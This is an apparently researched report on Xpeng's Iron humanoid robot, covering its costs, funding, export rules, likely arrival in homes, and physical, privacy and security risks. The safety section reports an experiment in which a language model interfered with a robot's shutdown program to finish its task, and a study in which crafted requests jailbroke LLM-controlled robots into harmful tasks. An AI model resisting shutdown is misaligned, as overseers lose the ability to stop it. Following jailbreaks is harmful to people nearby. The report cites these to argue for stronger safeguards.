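| Replaces 1.5 guides, no helper | 144,000 yuan | 96,000 yuan | 3.1 years |
| Helper for a quarter of the time | 108,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan | 5 years |
| Helper for half of the time | 72,000 yuan | 24,000 yuan | 12.5 years |
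| Helper all of the time | 0 | −48,000 yuan | never |

If someone has to help the robot more than a quarter of the time, it wears out before it pays for itself. How much supervision Iron needs therefore matters more to a shop than a moderate discount. If someone has to help half the time, even a robot at half the price would take more than six years to pay for itself.

Supervision costs less if a salesperson is already in the room and has little else to do. But the example leaves out interest, training and the space for a charger, and it assumes that an hour of Iron's work is worth as much as an hour of a person's.

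Xpeng describes Iron as a supplement to human staff. If so, the shop saves no wages and has to recover the robot's cost through extra sales. In the example, that cost is 108,000 yuan a year (60,000 for each year's share of the purchase price, spread over five years, and 48,000 to run it). If a car dealer earns 10,000 yuan on each car, also an assumption, Iron has to bring in about eleven extra sales a year. That seems possible while the robot is a novelty, but it may be much harder once every nearby dealer has one.

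Iron would pay for itself much sooner where wages are higher. If guides cost twice as much and everything else stayed the same, a robot that replaced 1.5 guides without a helper would pay for itself in 15 months instead of 37. This gives Xpeng a strong reason to sell Iron in richer countries.

### Who is paying for the development?

Xpeng can afford its robot research for now. It had 45.41 billion yuan in cash and similar reserves at the end of September. It has also arranged outside money for its robotics subsidiary, Dogotix, under an agreement dated 24 August 2026. XPeng's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction* (2026), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, breaks down the US$900 million:

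- **US$600 million from outside investors:** IDG Capital led the group, which includes Gaorong Ventures, Tencent and Alibaba.
- **US$200 million from Xpeng.**
- **US$100 million from executives:** He Xiaopeng agreed to put in US$80 million and Brian Gu US$20 million, through companies they own.

*XPeng’s Dogotix Robotics Unit Lined Up About US$900 Million, Warrants Aside* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo, points out that a third of that sum isn't outside money. The rest would pay for about 16 months of research at the 2026 rate. The agreement was still conditional in August, although Modern Robotics & A.I. has since described the money as raised.

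The deal values Dogotix at US$5 billion before the investment and US$6.3 billion after it. Of the US$1.3 billion increase, US$0.9 billion is new money and US$0.4 billion is the value of shares reserved for staff, which the higher figure counts as already issued.

Investors can also require Dogotix or Xpeng to buy back their shares if Dogotix doesn't complete a qualifying stock market listing within seven years, so the valuation overstates their confidence in the company. Xpeng's managers judged the price partly by comparing Dogotix with listed humanoid makers, so if those companies are overvalued, Dogotix probably is too. Caixin's *XPeng to Raise $900 Million for Robotics Unit* (2026) describes valuations in the sector as "lofty".

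The two executives will also receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at today's price. He Xiaopeng's warrants cover US$400 million of shares and cost him US$98.68. If the share price doubled, he could make US$400 million from them, and if it fell, he could let them lapse. His US$80 million investment suggests he believes in the business, but the warrants give him a large personal interest in optimistic forecasts about it.

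### Can Xpeng sell Iron abroad?

He Xiaopeng argues that robots face fewer supply problems and regulatory limits than expanding car production would. But two governments have restricted trade in robots since July.

The United States acted first. On 28 July 2026 its communications regulator, the FCC, added new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots to a list of equipment it considers a security risk, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026). CAICT's *United States* (2026) explains that robots on the list can't get FCC authorisation, so companies can't legally sell them there. Iron is therefore effectively shut out of the US market. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects the overall effect on Chinese makers to be "minimal" because many had already lowered their hopes for the US and were looking to Europe, according to humanoid.guide's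 *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*. But Iron still loses a market where high wages would have made it pay for itself sooner.

China's own export rules take effect on 29 December 2026. Notice No. 63 of 2026, from the commerce ministry and the customs administration, requires a licence to export a legged robot that meets any one of these conditions:

| Condition | Iron |
|---|---|
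| At least 80 kg with battery at its rated load, or at least 65 kg without battery | 62 kg |
| Top speed of at least 20 km/h | about 7 km/h |
| Range of at least 15 km | not stated; about 11 km in 1.5 hours at top speed |
| Jumps at least 60 cm or climbs over obstacles of at least 30 cm | not stated |
| Works reliably at 55 °C or above, or at −30 °C or below | not stated |
| Two-way radio or satellite communication | not stated |

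Iron doesn't have to pass every line of this table. A note in the rules exempts robots with one or two legs, unless they can be joined together into a controlled robot. The rules also cover powerful joint modules, but only those specially designed for controlled robots.

Xpeng vice-president Gu Jie said the company had checked Iron against the rules and that the rules don't affect exports of the complete robot, according to 东方财富网. The text of the notice supports this. Xpeng has kept its plan to start global deliveries in the second half of 2027.

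However, Gu Jie's statement covers complete robots, and the exemption for two-legged robots doesn't extend to software and technology. Exporters need a licence for operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms and model-training systems specially designed for any kind of legged robot. They also need one for technology for robot hands, sensors, task decisions and movement control, except movement control for basic research.

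This could complicate Xpeng's plan to earn money from Iron after the sale. A foreign partner developing new movements for the robot may need simulation or training tools that require a licence. It's also unclear from the notice how the rules apply to software already installed in an exempt robot, or to later updates. A licence requirement isn't a ban, but waiting for approval could slow down the partners expected to fill the Skills Store.

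Shipments of complete robots could also face delays. If a robot comes close to the limits without reaching them, the exporter has to state its exact specifications on the customs form. Customs officers who doubt the information can hold the goods until they resolve the matter.

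## How soon could Iron work in homes?

The forecast that Iron will reach homes in "one to two years" comes from Xpeng's co-president, Brian Gu, who spoke to CNBC after the unveiling on 25 November 2026. His statement was much more cautious than the headlines about it.

### What did Gu forecast?

The news site bdnews24.com (2026) gives the fullest version of Gu's statement in its Bengali report on the interview. Gu says Xpeng could perhaps start thinking about sending the robots to homes one to two years after they succeed in commercial settings. Gu doesn't give a sales date or mention any particular chore in the statement.

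Headlines soon omitted the conditions. The Bengali report's headline says robots will handle housework within two years, and Poultney's says Iron will reach homes in that time. TecStudio's *XPENG prevê robôs humanoides fazendo tarefas domésticas em até dois anos* (2026), which relies on another site's summary of the interview, adds laundry and dishes to the chores, but reports further down that a home version depends on the showroom trials and has no fixed timetable.

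Taken literally, the headlines would mean robots in homes between November 2027 and November 2028. Gu's condition implies later dates. Xpeng plans to deliver the first robots to customers towards the end of 2027. If it needed six months of customer use to call them a success, it would start thinking about homes between mid-2029 and mid-2030. If the trials in its own shops were enough, it could do so about a year earlier.

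Press accounts also differ on Gu's title. CNA called him vice-chairman and president in October, while others call him co-president. Either title is senior enough for him to speak for the company.

### Xpeng's earlier forecasts

| Date | Who | Forecast for homes | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Brian Gu | Available in perhaps half a decade | about 2030 |
| November 2025 | He Xiaopeng | Safe and useful at scale in 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
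| June 2026 | Xpeng's plan | First household deployments | 2028 |
| September 2026 | Staff at the Berlin trade fair | "One day" | none |
| November 2026 | Brian Gu | Could start thinking about it 1 to 2 years after commercial success | about 2028 to 2030 |

The first forecast comes from the South China Morning Post's *Xpeng says robotics industry will get bigger than automotive sector*. He Xiaopeng gave the second reluctantly, when reporters pressed him, according to Electrek. The 2028 target comes from *Xpeng Founder Steps In to Steer Robotics Business* (Huang, 2026).

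These dates describe different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Xpeng could place a few robots in homes in 2028 and still need until the 2030s to make them safe and useful in large numbers. The 2028 target is still a clear change of tone. In November 2025, the company ruled out household chores for the immediate future because messy, unpredictable homes could make a humanoid dangerous, according to Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly*.

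He Xiaopeng named two obstacles at that event, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). Safety was the biggest obstacle in homes, and a single robot hand cost as much as several years of a worker's pay. Pandaily's *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng Shares Vision for Humanoid Robots* reported an earlier statement, probably from February 2025, in which he put humanoids at level 2 on an autonomy scale that goes up to 5. He said they would have to reach level 4 before they could truly enter households.

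His description of himself in December 2026 as cautious about robots in the short term is closer to these statements than to the headlines. Gu also took a long view in April 2026, when he expected Xpeng's robot business to outgrow its car business within 10 to 20 years, according to Malay Mail (2026). Both men have a reason to sound hopeful, though, because Xpeng's shares had lost more than 55% of their value in 2026 by the time of the CNBC interview.

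### Why is a home harder than a showroom?

Xpeng controls its showrooms, so it can map the floor, move a plant that gets in the way and train Iron on the boot button of every car on display. Customers' kitchens all differ, and each family has its own rules about where things belong. In a home, Iron has to work out, for example, that the blue cup goes on the low shelf because the youngest child uses it, and remember that afterwards.

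The objects are harder to handle too. A car door always moves along the same arc, but a towel has a new shape each time someone drops it. Many things a household robot needs are behind a door, inside a drawer or under something else. Glassware causes a particular problem for a robot that judges distance with two cameras. The software has to match the same spot in both images, but a clear glass mostly shows what is behind it, so the software may match the wall instead and overestimate the distance to the glass.

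People in a showroom usually stand in front of the robot, but at home a toddler may crawl up behind it or a cat may lie down on the stairs. Iron can climb stairs, but a robot with its cameras in its head can't see its feet while carrying a full laundry basket. Bathroom and kitchen floors also get wet. A walking foot pushes sideways with roughly a fifth of the weight on it, so it slips if the coefficient of friction drops much below 0.2, which can happen on soapy tiles. Falling on a wet floor could also damage Iron, which is only splash-proof.

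Finally, a home has no technician to help when the robot falls. Staff carried Iron away after it fell in the Shenzhen mall, but a pensioner who lives alone can't lift a 62 kg robot off the kitchen floor. A home version therefore has to stand up by itself after a fall, or at least fall where it doesn't block the way.

### Can Iron clear a table?

Clearing a table after dinner is an ordinary chore that doesn't require using tools or climbing stairs. The right-hand column compares each step with what Iron has done in public or what Xpeng says it can do.

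| Step | Ability it needs | Iron's record |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to clear | Understand the request, and leave the half-full glass and the homework | Conversation shown, this kind of judgement not shown |
| Walk to the table | Find a path between chairs and people | Shown in Xpeng's buildings and at the motor show |
| Locate each item | Judge the position of glass, shiny metal and overlapping plates | Not shown |
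| Pick up a fork | Get a fingertip under a thin object that lies flat | Pinching claimed, no success rate published |
| Stack the plates | Feel weight and slip, and deal with leftovers | Gentle grip claimed for eggs and crisps, stacking not shown |
| Carry the stack to the kitchen | Walk while both hands hold something level | Not shown |
| Load the dishwasher | Pull out a rack and fit each item into a free slot | Not shown |
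| Wipe the table | Press evenly with a wet cloth over the whole surface | Not shown |

Iron has a good record on household tasks that resemble giving a showroom tour, but little record on anything that involves its hands. According to TecStudio, Gu said the hardest challenge is getting the robot to walk, talk and use its hands at the same time without falling or losing focus. A home robot would need to do this to answer a child's question while carrying plates, for example.

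Dinner for four easily leaves 24 items on the table. If Iron handled each correctly 99% of the time, it would drop or misplace something after about one dinner in five. An owner might forgive a misplaced spoon, but probably not a broken glass every few weeks.

### How do robots do in homes they have never seen?

A robot trained in one kitchen may not be able to work in another, so the most useful experiments test robots in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence published one such experiment in 2025, using its π0.5 model, which matched Xpeng's arm model in the LIBERO simulation. The company trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. It then tested the model in three homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket.

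The robots did much of the work, and some jobs took 10 to 15 minutes. They did better in a new home when the training data covered more homes. With data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. This is encouraging for Xpeng because it suggests that a robot doesn't have to train in every customer's home. But three test homes are a small sample, and the scores gave partial credit, so a robot could earn a respectable score without finishing the job.

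*Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru et al., 2024) tested simpler actions in more places. The robot opened doors and drawers, picked up napkins and paper bags, and stood fallen objects upright in 25 new environments. It succeeded about 74% of the time on the first attempt, and 90% when a second AI model checked the result and prompted a retry after a failure. The gain supports the earlier point that detecting a failure can help more than greater precision. A robot that still fails one time in ten needs someone nearby.

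Clutter makes home robots much less reliable, which limits their use for tidying. In *OK-Robot* (2024), Liu and colleagues tested a robot in ten real homes by having it pick up named objects and put them elsewhere. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and about 82% when the rooms were tidier.

The robots in these three experiments had wheels and simple grippers, so they couldn't fall over and had few finger joints to control. Iron has to solve the same problems while balancing on two legs and coordinating 42 joints in its hands. Its fingers may eventually let it do more than a gripper can, but for the first few years they could well make it less reliable.

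Two of the three experiments date from 2024, and the software has since improved quickly. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a successor, π*0.6, which learns from its own attempts and human corrections as well as demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. A robot running π*0.6 also folded laundry in a home that was new to it.

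### How have other home robots fared?

The best-known humanoid on sale for homes is NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X. It weighs about 30 kg, half as much as Iron. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned the first American deliveries for 2026. The purchase price is less than half the minimum He Xiaopeng gave for Iron.

1X also asks buyers for full access to their homes to collect data for training its AI, according to BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin*. If the robot can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely.

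In a test for The Wall Street Journal shortly before orders opened, NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with an operator controlling it throughout. At that speed, the 24 items from dinner would take 40 minutes. Because a human was in control, the slow speed shows that this early version was limited by its body as well as its AI. Four months later, a headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page described a $20,000 humanoid that unloads dishwashers and waters plants but "still needs help".

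Remote help can be a sensible way to start, since it gets the chore done and records an example for training, but it is expensive if it continues. If an operator costs $20 an hour and each robot needs an hour of help a day, the help costs $600 a month, more than the whole $499 subscription. At ten minutes a day it would cost $100, which a company could probably afford. The minutes of remote help per day would therefore be a better measure of a home robot's progress than the number of orders.

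Figure, another American maker, designed its Figure 03 partly for homes, with soft coverings and washable fabric. In January 2026 it released a video of one of its robots unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes, which the company says the robot did without human help. This is much closer to clearing a table than anything Xpeng has shown, but Figure released the footage itself and chose the kitchen. Figure 03 has since entered mass production, according to Live Science.

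Chinese companies are also trying to put robots in homes. eWeek's *XPENG CEO Leads Humanoid Robot Push as Mass Production Nears* reports that UBTech has opened preorders for a household humanoid, the U1. In Beijing, customers can already book a cleaning service that brings a robot with mechanical arms. Fortune (2026) reports that the robot can arrange shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but that someone comes with it.

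A service like the one in Beijing may work better than selling the robot during Iron's first years in homes. The customer doesn't have to buy a robot, the company can send one only to suitable flats, and someone is there if it gets stuck. Xpeng would also collect recordings from many different homes, and that kind of variety helped π0.5. But the service saves little labour while a person has to accompany the robot.

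### The case for a short wait

Supporters of an early date can point to the speed at which robot software improves. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the pace. To go from 90% success on a simple action to 99.9%, a robot has to make 100 times fewer mistakes, which means halving its failures between six and seven times:

2^6.6 ≈ 100

This takes a little over three years if failures halve every six months, or until about mid-2033 if they halve once a year. π*0.6 appeared seven months after π0.5, closer to the faster pace, but its gains came on selected tasks that the robots had practised. There is no good evidence yet that failures in unfamiliar homes fall that quickly year after year.

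Production is also growing faster than analysts expected. Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for Chinese humanoid sales in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000, as Huang reported, and AgiBot's total rose from 5,000 robots in January to 15,000 in June. Makers of many products find that costs drop by a fairly constant share each time their total output doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − share saved per doubling)^number of doublings

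If each doubling of Xpeng's total output cut the cost of a robot by 20% (an assumed rate), five doublings would reduce it from 150,000 yuan to about 49,000. Total output would have to grow 32-fold, for example from 10,000 robots to 320,000. That is possible by the early 2030s if businesses buy Iron in large numbers, which is another reason home use depends on commercial success.

The hands may already have become much cheaper. If a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and "several years" meant three, one hand cost 240,000 yuan in November 2025. He Xiaopeng's latest price and margin imply that the whole robot costs only about 150,000 yuan. Either Xpeng has made its hands drastically cheaper within a year or his comparison was loose. A published price for a replacement hand would show which is true.

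### The case for a long one

Proving that hardware is durable takes time, even when software improves quickly. A hand used two hours a day has to work for 3,650 hours to last five years. Xpeng can run a hundred hands day and night in a laboratory and finish that test in five months, but the test won't include the crumbs, hot pans and washing-up water of a real kitchen. If the hand then fails, the engineers have to change it and start again. Such a failure is a realistic worry because He Xiaopeng reported rapid wear in the factory trial.

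Training data also remain scarce. CGTN (2025) reported that Xpeng acknowledged the problem and set up its data facility partly to solve it. The Guangzhou facility can imitate many kitchens, but not the full variety of homes.

Cost is another obstacle. A shop can use a robot for eight hours a day, but most households don't have that many hours of chores. A cleaner who charges 50 yuan an hour and comes for two hours every day would cost 36,500 yuan a year. With the same price, lifespan and running costs as in the shop example, Iron would cost 108,000 yuan a year, about three times as much. Even at NEO's price, the robot would cost twice as much as the cleaner, who also works faster and can clean the bathroom.

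Where wages are high, at $30 an hour, the same two hours a day cost $21,900 a year, more than the price of a NEO. A robot may therefore make financial sense in American homes first, but Iron is shut out of that market. Xpeng's best early customers are probably wealthy households in China and Europe, or families who need help at night or can't find a carer.

Some people who stand to gain from optimism about humanoids also expect a long wait. In August 2026 the chief executive of a company known for its backflipping robots said the field was still years from its "ChatGPT moment", according to a headline on the same Fortune page, although the company's shares had just risen 460%. Brooks, the Roomba co-founder who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, has dismissed Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking".

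Morgan Stanley's forecast also implies a slow start in homes, despite the upward revision. The bank expects 262,000 humanoid sales in China in 2030 and 2.6 million in 2035. If China has 400 million homes and every robot sold in 2030 went into a different one, about one home in 1,500 would get a robot that year. Most of those robots will probably go to businesses instead.

The evidence for a short wait makes trials in a small number of homes plausible around 2028, especially with remote help or a visiting employee. It doesn't yet support the claim that Iron could do the housework alone in an ordinary flat by then. He Xiaopeng's range of 2030 to 2035 is more credible for that than the headlines, and reaching it by 2030 would require failures to keep halving about every six months.

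## What could go wrong, and what safeguards exist?

Iron weighs as much as a slim adult and has to balance on two feet, so its most obvious hazard is falling on someone. It could also trap fingers, misunderstand a request, record a household all day or give a hacker a way in. Xpeng sorts its safeguards into five groups (psychological, physical, interaction, privacy and quality), according to 凤凰网科技. The reports from AI Day list many protective functions but few test results.

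### Falling

The energy of a fall depends on how far the robot's centre of mass drops. In a standing person it is slightly above half their height, which for Iron would be about 0.9 m:

energy = mass × gravity × height = 62 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 550 joules

If Iron tipped over without bending, its head would hit the floor at roughly 7 metres per second (25 km/h). The robot's fall would have about the same energy as a 5 kg bowling ball dropped from 11 metres.

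A child in the way would absorb only part of the fall's energy, but even a tenth of it could badly injure a toddler, since tens of joules have been enough to fracture adult skulls in laboratory tests. Thicker padding would reduce the force. Stopping 55 joules over 2 cm takes an average of 2,750 newtons, compared with 1,100 over 5 cm. After the impact, the robot's weight could also stop a trapped child from breathing, because Iron weighs about five times as much as a 12 kg two-year-old.

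智东西 describes a fall protection system that Xpeng has developed for Iron. If someone pushes Iron, it adjusts its posture and braces itself with both hands. If it can't stay up, it bends its knees to soften the fall, which Xpeng says cuts the impact energy by about 40%. That would still leave about 330 joules. The article doesn't specify what kind of fall Xpeng used for the comparison.

Bending the knees may help more by changing where the robot lands. A robot that falls stiffly endangers anyone within about 1.7 metres, while one that sinks to its knees first lands closer to its feet. But the robot needs its hands free to brace itself, and in a home it may be carrying plates or a laundry basket.

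After a fall, Iron checks itself for faults. If it finds none, it tries to stand up and resume work. If it finds a serious one, it cuts its power and calls an administrator. Staff had to carry Iron away after its fall in the Shenzhen mall, so either it couldn't yet get up by itself or that ability failed that day.

### Why can an emergency stop make it fall?

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory robot arm cuts power to its motors, and brakes lock the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, and without it the knees and hips can give way. Pressing the button to free someone's hand could drop the robot on them. Joint brakes would help only if Iron were standing squarely on both feet, because a robot that freezes mid-step tips over.

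Engineers can instead make the robot move to a safe position before the power goes off. Iron could kneel or sit down first, which might take a second or two, but only if its balance software and motors still work. If a software fault is making an arm thrash about, cutting the power immediately may be less dangerous, even if the robot falls. A good design therefore needs both kinds of stop and a clear rule for when to use each.

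Gasgoo reports that users can stop Iron with an app, physical buttons or a remote control with an emergency stop. 凤凰网科技 describes these as independent of each other, which helps if one breaks. Neither outlet says whether each one makes the robot kneel or cuts its power. The app is probably the least dependable in an emergency, since the user has to find and unlock a phone. A button on the robot is quick to press, but the robot could fall on the person pressing it.

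Xpeng also lists a balance control system for when the robot becomes unstable, and duplicated communication, which gives signals inside the robot a second path if the first fails. If each path had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one day in a million. But water or a software error could disable both at once. The robot may also fall if a knee motor fails while it is walking, even if both paths still work.

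### Striking and crushing

Iron's version of the automatic emergency braking in Xpeng's cars can stop the robot in as little as one second, 凤凰网科技 reports. If it slows evenly from its top speed of 2 metres per second, it still travels a metre in that time:

stopping distance = speed × stopping time ÷ 2

The robot also needs time to detect the person. A walking robot that stops too abruptly pitches forward, which limits how hard it can brake. To stop from top speed in one second, Iron has to push against the floor about 18 cm ahead of its centre of mass (0.9 × 2 ÷ 9.8), and to stop faster it has to push even farther ahead. In a home with small children, a lower speed limit would be more reliable than harder braking, because halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

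Xpeng claims that Iron's hands and arms control contact force precisely and react within milliseconds to prevent pinching. The reports don't give the maximum force that its fingers or joints can exert on a person. For comparison, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, limits sustained force to 140 newtons on an adult's hand and 65 on the face. Limits for children would have to be lower.

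Xpeng also advertises that Iron keeps its grip when something bumps into it. This is useful if the robot is holding a glass, but not if it is holding a child's wrist or someone's hair. In those cases the pinch protection should override the grip, but the accounts don't specify which has priority.

### Battery fire

The 600 watt-hour battery assumed earlier would store about 2.2 million joules, nearly 4,000 times the energy released in Iron's fall. Xpeng's own impact and nail tests of the solid-state battery are encouraging, but an independent result would be more convincing.

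It's also unclear whether Iron's self-check after a fall includes the battery. A damaged cell can catch fire hours later, and Iron can dock with its charger by itself, possibly while everyone is asleep. Until more is known, a sensible owner would put the charger near a smoke alarm and away from the only exit.

### How does a model's mistake become a movement?

A robot can act on the kind of mistake that a person could ignore in a chatbot's answer. If Iron's planning model mistakes a bottle of cleaning fluid for juice, the lower layers of software may competently carry out a plan to hand the bottle to a child, without bumping into anything or squeezing too hard. The separate monitor for safe movement would not intervene, because the robot would be moving safely toward the wrong goal.

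*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several language models could recognise harmful tasks that someone might give a robot. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and most accepted an instruction to take away a user's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. The study tested the models' judgement, not a robot's actions, and the models are now several generations old.

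In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner through parts of an office errand, delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. Some of the model-controlled robots also drove down stairs. A vacuum cleaner that falls down stairs may damage only itself, but Iron could fall on someone below.

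Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported the most relevant experiment for Iron's stop buttons in early 2026. A language model controlled a robot dog on patrol and could see a person press a shutdown button. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot, and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model interfered with the shutdown program to finish its task. It could do this because it had access to that program. A stop button should therefore act through hardware the AI model can't alter. Xpeng describes its three stops as independent, but that doesn't establish that they work this way, since they could be independent of each other and still all pass through the same computer.

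Newer models may well do better on all these tests. But Iron's chips limit it to fairly small models, so good results from the largest data-centre models wouldn't necessarily apply to it. Iron can contact an administrator when something blocks its task, which is a useful safeguard when the robot detects a problem, but not when its model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Does private data stay on the robot?

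Iron needs its cameras and microphones on to do its job. It maps a new place by walking through it once and, according to 智东西, writes a report at the end of each working day. In a home, such records could reveal the floor plan and when the family is out. Le Fil Robotique's summary *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) describes the American restrictions on foreign robots as broadly targeting mobile machines that can collect detailed information about their surroundings.

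In November 2025, Xpeng promised that "Privacy data does not leave the robot", calling this a "Fourth Law" added to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. TechNode reported this as a guarantee that users' private data would never leave Iron. Xpeng's August 2026 funding announcement, *More than $900 million raised*, made a weaker claim, that running the AI model on the robot brings "enhanced data security".

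The original promise is hard to reconcile with some of Iron's newer functions. According to 智东西, the robot can recognise a customer who returns to a shop and use what it learned on the first visit. If the shop has two Irons and the customer meets the other one on the second visit, that robot needs data from the first, sent directly or through a server, to recognise the customer. The same problem arises when Xpeng replaces a broken robot and the owner wants to keep the old one's memories.

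Some other connected services are easier to reconcile with the promise. Charging by the token requires only a count of tokens, not the conversation, and software updates mainly send data to the robot. Internet searches are less private, because a query may repeat what a customer said. Training is the hardest to reconcile, because a recording of Iron learning to tidy a bedroom would help Xpeng improve its models but would also be very private.

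Xpeng could technically keep its 2025 promise by defining "privacy data" narrowly, for example as names and faces, and uploading everything else. Gasgoo and 凤凰网科技 both describe a dedicated security key on the robot but don't repeat that promise. A security key is a secret number that can be used to encrypt stored data or verify that an update is genuine. Encryption would stop a thief from reading a stolen memory chip, but not Xpeng's own software, which needs the data to work, from sending it elsewhere. A buyer would learn more from a full list of what Iron transmits, checked by a laboratory that monitors the robot's network traffic.

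Face recognition can expose private information even if no data leaves the robot. If Iron remembers 10,000 customers and wrongly matches a new face to a stored one once in a million comparisons (both figures are invented), it will mistake about 1% of new visitors for someone else. It might then greet a stranger with details of another customer's visit.

The law also limits how Xpeng can use facial data. Since June 2025, Chinese rules have generally required this data to stay on the recognition device unless the person gives separate consent, so part of the "Fourth Law" restates a legal duty. EU data protection law usually requires explicit consent to identify someone by their face. That is difficult for a robot that has to scan a person's face to check whether they have consented.

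### Hacking

Security researchers have already found serious flaws in humanoids on the market. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, that let an attacker within wireless range take full control. An infected robot could also infect others nearby. Alias Robotics, a security company, found that a G1 sent data about its sensors and condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the user. Unitree later said it had fixed most of the problems.

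Some attacks on robots require only words. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) reports that specially written requests made three robots accept harmful tasks that their language models would normally refuse, often with a 100% success rate. Strangers have many chances to try this on a robot that talks to everyone in a shop.

No independent security test of Iron is known, so it is unclear whether Iron shares these weaknesses. Xpeng says it developed the chips, models and operating system itself. This lets it fix faults without waiting for a supplier and makes known flaws in common software less useful to attackers, but it also means fewer outsiders have examined the code. Iron also has many possible entry points, including its app, remote control, over-the-air updates and skills from outside developers. If every Iron runs the same software, one flaw could affect the whole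 fleet.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards. Cybersecurity also affects physical safety, because an attacker who controls the motors can cause a fall or block the stop command from the app.

### Which standards and laws apply?

The existing standards don't fit Iron well. ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots, so it suits a showroom guide or a household helper, and it accounts for physical contact between robots and people. But the current edition dates from 2014, and its replacement had reached the final draft stage by June 2026.

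A second standard addresses the problem of balance. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots that may become unstable without power. But it rules out household use and covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even after publication it won't apply to Iron's first job in car showrooms. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by a parts supplier that takes part in the standards work, says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

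Engineers have to agree on how to measure a humanoid's balance before anyone can certify that it balances safely. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has a chapter on stability. According to The Robot Report, the group wants measurable criteria, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls. An agreed test could, for example, set how hard a push a robot must withstand and how far from its feet it may land. Xpeng's 40% figure could then be compared with other makers' results.

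| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in private and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a revision at final draft in June |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft in June |
| Chinese mandatory humanoid standards | Ethics, electrical safety, mechanical safety and other topics | Proposed projects, open for comment from 3 to 9 December |
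| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses of AI, and AI in certain regulated products | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively |

China's plans are the broadest. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft goal of at least 100 key standards by 2028. In December the industry ministry then proposed nine mandatory standards, including one for the ethical design of humanoids, according to Xinhua. The ethics standard would require encrypted storage of biometric data, automatic protection in private settings, and permanent destruction of the data on scrapped robots.

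The proposed standard would also restrict emotional attachment to robots. Robots would have to keep reminding users that they are machines, ask before intimate physical contact, and let users switch off any emotional mode with one button. Xpeng promotes Iron partly for its "emotional value", and He Xiaopeng told the AI Day audience that the longer people interact with Iron, the better it understands them. A mandatory standard could require Xpeng to limit this appeal in Chinese homes. But these are only proposals to write standards, so they are very unlikely to bind the robots Xpeng builds in January.

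Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the delays to the EU's AI Act don't postpone its Machinery Regulation. Xpeng plans to start global sales in the second half of 2027, so any Iron sold in the EU will have to comply with that regulation. Makers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess some safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Iron's pedestrian braking could be one of these, depending on how Xpeng built it. The same article describes a review of five ISO texts meant for humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published at the time of the review. Xpeng may therefore have to show that Iron is safe without a finished standard to follow.

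How the AI Act applies to Iron depends largely on what the robot does. It could fall under the stricter rules for biometric identification if it recognises customers' faces, but probably wouldn't if it only answers questions about a car's boot.

No certificate for Iron under any of these rules is publicly known. Most of the rules aren't finished or don't yet apply, but Xpeng could already seek certification under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. Other humanoid makers have gone to outside testers. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland gave AGIBOT's A3 Ultra certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). Such certificates mean that someone other than the maker has checked the robot, but they don't prove that it is safe around a toddler.
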